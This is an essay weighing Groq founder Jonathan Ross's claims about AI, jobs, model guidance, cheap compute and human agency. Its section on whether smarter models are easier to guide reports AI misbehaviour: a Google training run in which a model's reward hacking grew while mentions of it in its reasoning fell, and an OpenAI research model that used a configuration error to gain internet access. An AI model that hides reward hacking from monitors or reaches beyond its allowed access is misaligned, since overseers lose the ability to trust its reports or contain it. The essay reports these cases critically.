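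Ross's reply works for hurt pride, which may well fade as he expects. Go players have shown that people can keep learning and competing after a machine has surpassed them. But in Paris, Ross also said that people would stop being afraid of AI. People can get used to a danger long before anyone has dealt with it, and they would have good reason to stop fearing AI only if somebody had made the systems safe to live with by then.

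## How the comparison fits Ross's optimism

In 2025 Ross gave a less comforting answer to a question much like the one in Paris. At the end of a podcast interview, Pioneers of AI's *With Groq, Jonathan Ross is taking AI inference to new speeds*, the host Rana el Kaliouby asked him what it means to be human if AI becomes smarter, more creative and more empathetic than people. Ross said that people would have to figure this out, and that he worried they would hand their decisions over to AI. Neither of them mentions the telescope in the published transcript.

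Ross is cheerful for most of the interview, though. He expects AI to create more work than people can do, thinks smarter models will be easier to guide, and wants computing to become almost free.

### Too few workers

Ross gives three reasons for expecting labor shortages. One is that people use a service more when it improves. After an excellent customer support call in which AI did everything except a final check by a human, an acquaintance told Ross that AI would take every support job. When Ross asked how often he called support, the acquaintance said he never did because it was a terrible experience, but he would call more if it were always this good. Ross concludes that businesses will spend more on support even if people do a smaller share of the work.

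However, a business can spend more on support without employing more people. If the human part of each call shrinks to a tenth, the number of calls must rise more than tenfold before support lines need extra staff. Ross gives no figures for either change. He says in the same interview that companies' cloud budgets are getting close to their staff budgets, so much of the new spending could go to companies like his.

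He also expects new kinds of jobs. Nobody was a software engineer a hundred years ago, and Groq was looking for its first head of prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI models. Ross thinks programming will eventually need only ordinary language, which would let anyone who can speak start a business. Companies that need fewer employees could also make money from ideas that used to be unprofitable, so there would be more companies.

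His last reason is that AI will make things so cheap that many people will work part-time or retire early. This would make workers scarce by taking people out of the workforce, but only if their incomes hold up while prices fall, and a 24-year-old who can't find a first job can't afford to retire.

Ross held to this view later in 2025. The agenda for 20VC's *Groq Founder, Jonathan Ross* (2025), the episode in which he repeated the telescope comparison, includes a segment on why AI will lead to too many jobs. In *An endless demand for compute*, from June 2026, he said that people will need more compute as long as civilization has unsolved problems, such as cancer and aging. But the need for compute could grow forever without the need for workers growing too, since AI might do the extra work.

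So far there is neither mass unemployment nor a general shortage of workers. According to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, while hiring stalled and payrolls shrank slightly. In a general shortage, employers would be competing for staff.

The national figure also doesn't show what is happening to young people. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow US employment from the release of ChatGPT to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed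 ones (0.89/1.10 is about 0.81), compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more.

Part of this fits Ross's account. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Where they use it to support their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. But Ross's own example, customer support, isn't encouraging for beginners. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, cites customer service as a case where employment is stable or growing among older workers but not among young ones.

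Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or control for rising interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI was in wide use. Ross gave no date for the shortages he predicted, so they may still come, but too late for some of the people now looking for a first job.

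### Whether smarter models are easier to guide

When el Kaliouby asked how to build guardrails, Ross said that models first learn from the internet, where much of the writing lacks subtlety. With more training and a little fine-tuning on selected examples, he said, they start to behave more like rational, intelligent entities. He suspects that guiding them still takes work but that "the work actually gets easier, the smarter the models get".

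This is partly right, because a model that understands an instruction better is less likely to break it by mistake. But people also have to check whether the model did what they wanted, and they can't always tell from its own account.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example of this at Google, where a training run accidentally penalized a model for what it wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts. These shortcuts were reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought the training was working. But signs of hacking in its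 solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also grew by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

This was a small run that was not used in any released model, and the cause was a training mistake rather than the model's intelligence. Dragan and Popa also report that Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's most advanced models, did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Google's results therefore show that a model can look better behaved while behaving worse, but not that models get harder to guide as they get smarter.

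OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) stated that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts) on its latest models for two weeks, and it was holding back its largest planned run. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, and announced on 23 October that training had resumed.

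OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company hopes to reach the standard of aviation or nuclear power, but expects this to be difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

Ross could still be right about everyday use. A smarter model may follow ordinary instructions more reliably but need stronger containment, because its rare failures can do more damage. Smarter models can also help with safety work. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company's strongest models continually test the barriers around its training systems, which now have no live internet access. But safety work as a whole doesn't seem to be getting easier, given that a leading laboratory stopped training twice in two months to improve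 its safeguards.

### Cheap compute, and who gains from it

Ross told el Kaliouby that Groq's mission was to drive the cost of compute to zero so that access would not be limited to the wealthiest people. He asked her to imagine competing against someone who could call on a thousand PhD students at any moment. Groq gave away small amounts of compute and made businesses pay for larger amounts, much as a hotel lets guests charge their phones for free but would bill anyone running a data center.

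He traces this aim to his time at Google. Another company tried to recruit him by arguing that the world needed a second strong maker of AI chips besides Google. Ross thought two was not much better than one, and that everyone should have access.

His plan for getting there would concentrate much of the world's AI compute supply in one company. In *Risks, Rewards, and Building the Unicorn Chip Company Taking on Nvidia*, an episode of The Eric Ries Show, he said that Groq should produce most of the world's AI compute so that a small number of entities would not control AI. In *Conversation with Groq CEO Jonathan Ross*, the Paris talk, he predicted that Groq would have about half of the world's inference compute by the end of 2025. In the same talk, he complained that Nvidia had bought up the supply of essential components for years ahead.

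By the end of 2025, Ross was moving to Nvidia. He said in *Leaving Google, Founding Groq & Building the Future of AI* that Groq had asked to buy about 100,000 of Nvidia's GPUs to run alongside its own chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thought it better to offer the combination to all of Nvidia's customers. The deal may therefore have given more people access to fast, cheap AI, but not control over it, while leaving fewer independent companies to supply it.

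Ross has had a business interest in calming people's fear of AI, first at Groq and now at Nvidia, because frightened people may use less of it or support laws that restrict it. His Paris audience had just heard that Groq's chips produced text at about a tenth of the cost of a modern GPU. His business interest is a good reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it. Galileo also stood to gain from his discovery of Jupiter's moons, which he named after the Medici family, whose patronage he wanted, and the discovery was correct.

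People who sell AI don't always play down its dangers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the July statement asking for ways to slow development. Ross doesn't dismiss the dangers either. According to the summary of a 2024 interview on the podcast Future in Review, he acknowledged open questions about control and stressed safety and transparency.

### The worry he ranks highest

Ross told el Kaliouby that he is less worried about AI taking over or taking jobs than about what happens when people don't have to work. He compared this to growing up with a trust fund. Wealth is a benefit, but a child who can sit on a couch all day may never find a sense of purpose.

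This worry is consistent with his forecast of labor shortages. He expects shortages partly because many people will be able to stop working, and those people would then have to find a purpose elsewhere. The worry therefore becomes more pressing if his economic optimism proves right.

He also fears that people will give up their agency, meaning their power to make the decisions that matter to them. He said people will be tempted to let AI make their decisions because decisions are hard. He thinks it is wise to let AI make the simple ones, since a person can make only so many decisions in a day, but he thinks people should still make the important ones themselves.

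Ross was concerned about human agency before his first known use of the telescope comparison. In November 2023, SiliconANGLE's *Inside Groq's LPU and its impact on generative AI* described Groq's belief in an AI economy powered by human agency, and Ross later called preserving agency one of the company's core missions. Talking about agency was useful marketing, especially when he presented cheaper compute as the way to preserve it. But cheaper compute can't stop people from habitually handing over decisions, and may well encourage them to, so this part of his concern does little to help his sales.

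The worry is also closer to the fear of an AI takeover than his ranking suggests. If people kept handing important decisions to AI because it was convenient, they could end up with as little control as if AI had seized it. Whoever trained the models would gain influence too. Ross raised a version of this danger when he asked what would happen if the Chinese government trained a model to recommend a particular candidate in an election.

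### Finding a place and keeping it

Ross suggests in the telescope comparison that people come to understand their place, but in the el Kaliouby interview he suggests that they may give that place away. He does not connect the two ideas in any known version of the comparison, and whether they are compatible depends on what he means by "our place".

If he means people's rank among possible minds, the two ideas conflict. Someone who has calmly accepted that AI is more intelligent has a good reason to let it decide. Unease might make the same person check its advice or insist on deciding alone. The comparison could therefore calm people and make Ross's other worry more likely to come true.

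He could instead mean a role, like that of a patient who accepts that a surgeon knows far more about an operation but still decides whether to have it. Ross describes such a role in *Leaving Google, Founding Groq & Building the Future of AI*, where he expects people to become "leaders of AI", who leave the work and the answers to machines and concentrate on asking the right questions. People would then be less intelligent than their AI systems but would still direct them.

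Ross's own habits show how this might work. He has had no driver's license since he was 18, because he would rather spend the time thinking: "I don't need to control driving. I want to control thinking." He would also happily give an AI agent a budget and let it buy what it needs for a hobby project without telling him. He thinks people should delegate simple decisions like these, which have limited consequences.

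The line is harder to draw for another of his projects, a daily brief in which AI researches the news for him. He used to read the full text, but now he has AI reduce it to headlines and asks follow-up questions about what interests him. He still asks the questions, but the AI's choice of headlines influences which ones occur to him. People could lose some control over their thinking this way without deciding to.

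Leading also takes skill. Ross says he was a terrible leader when he started Groq, and that learning to manage people probably set the company back three to four years. He gave too much freedom to people who weren't ready for it, and work stopped. A manager soon notices when staff stop working, but has much less warning of a problem when an AI system keeps producing plausible results, as happened in Google's training run.

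"Understanding our place" can therefore cover both of Ross's ideas if our place is a role in which people keep making the important decisions. But the history of astronomy gives no reason to expect people to keep that role. They keep it only by continuing to make those decisions, whereas the Earth stayed in its orbit whether or not anybody understood where it was.
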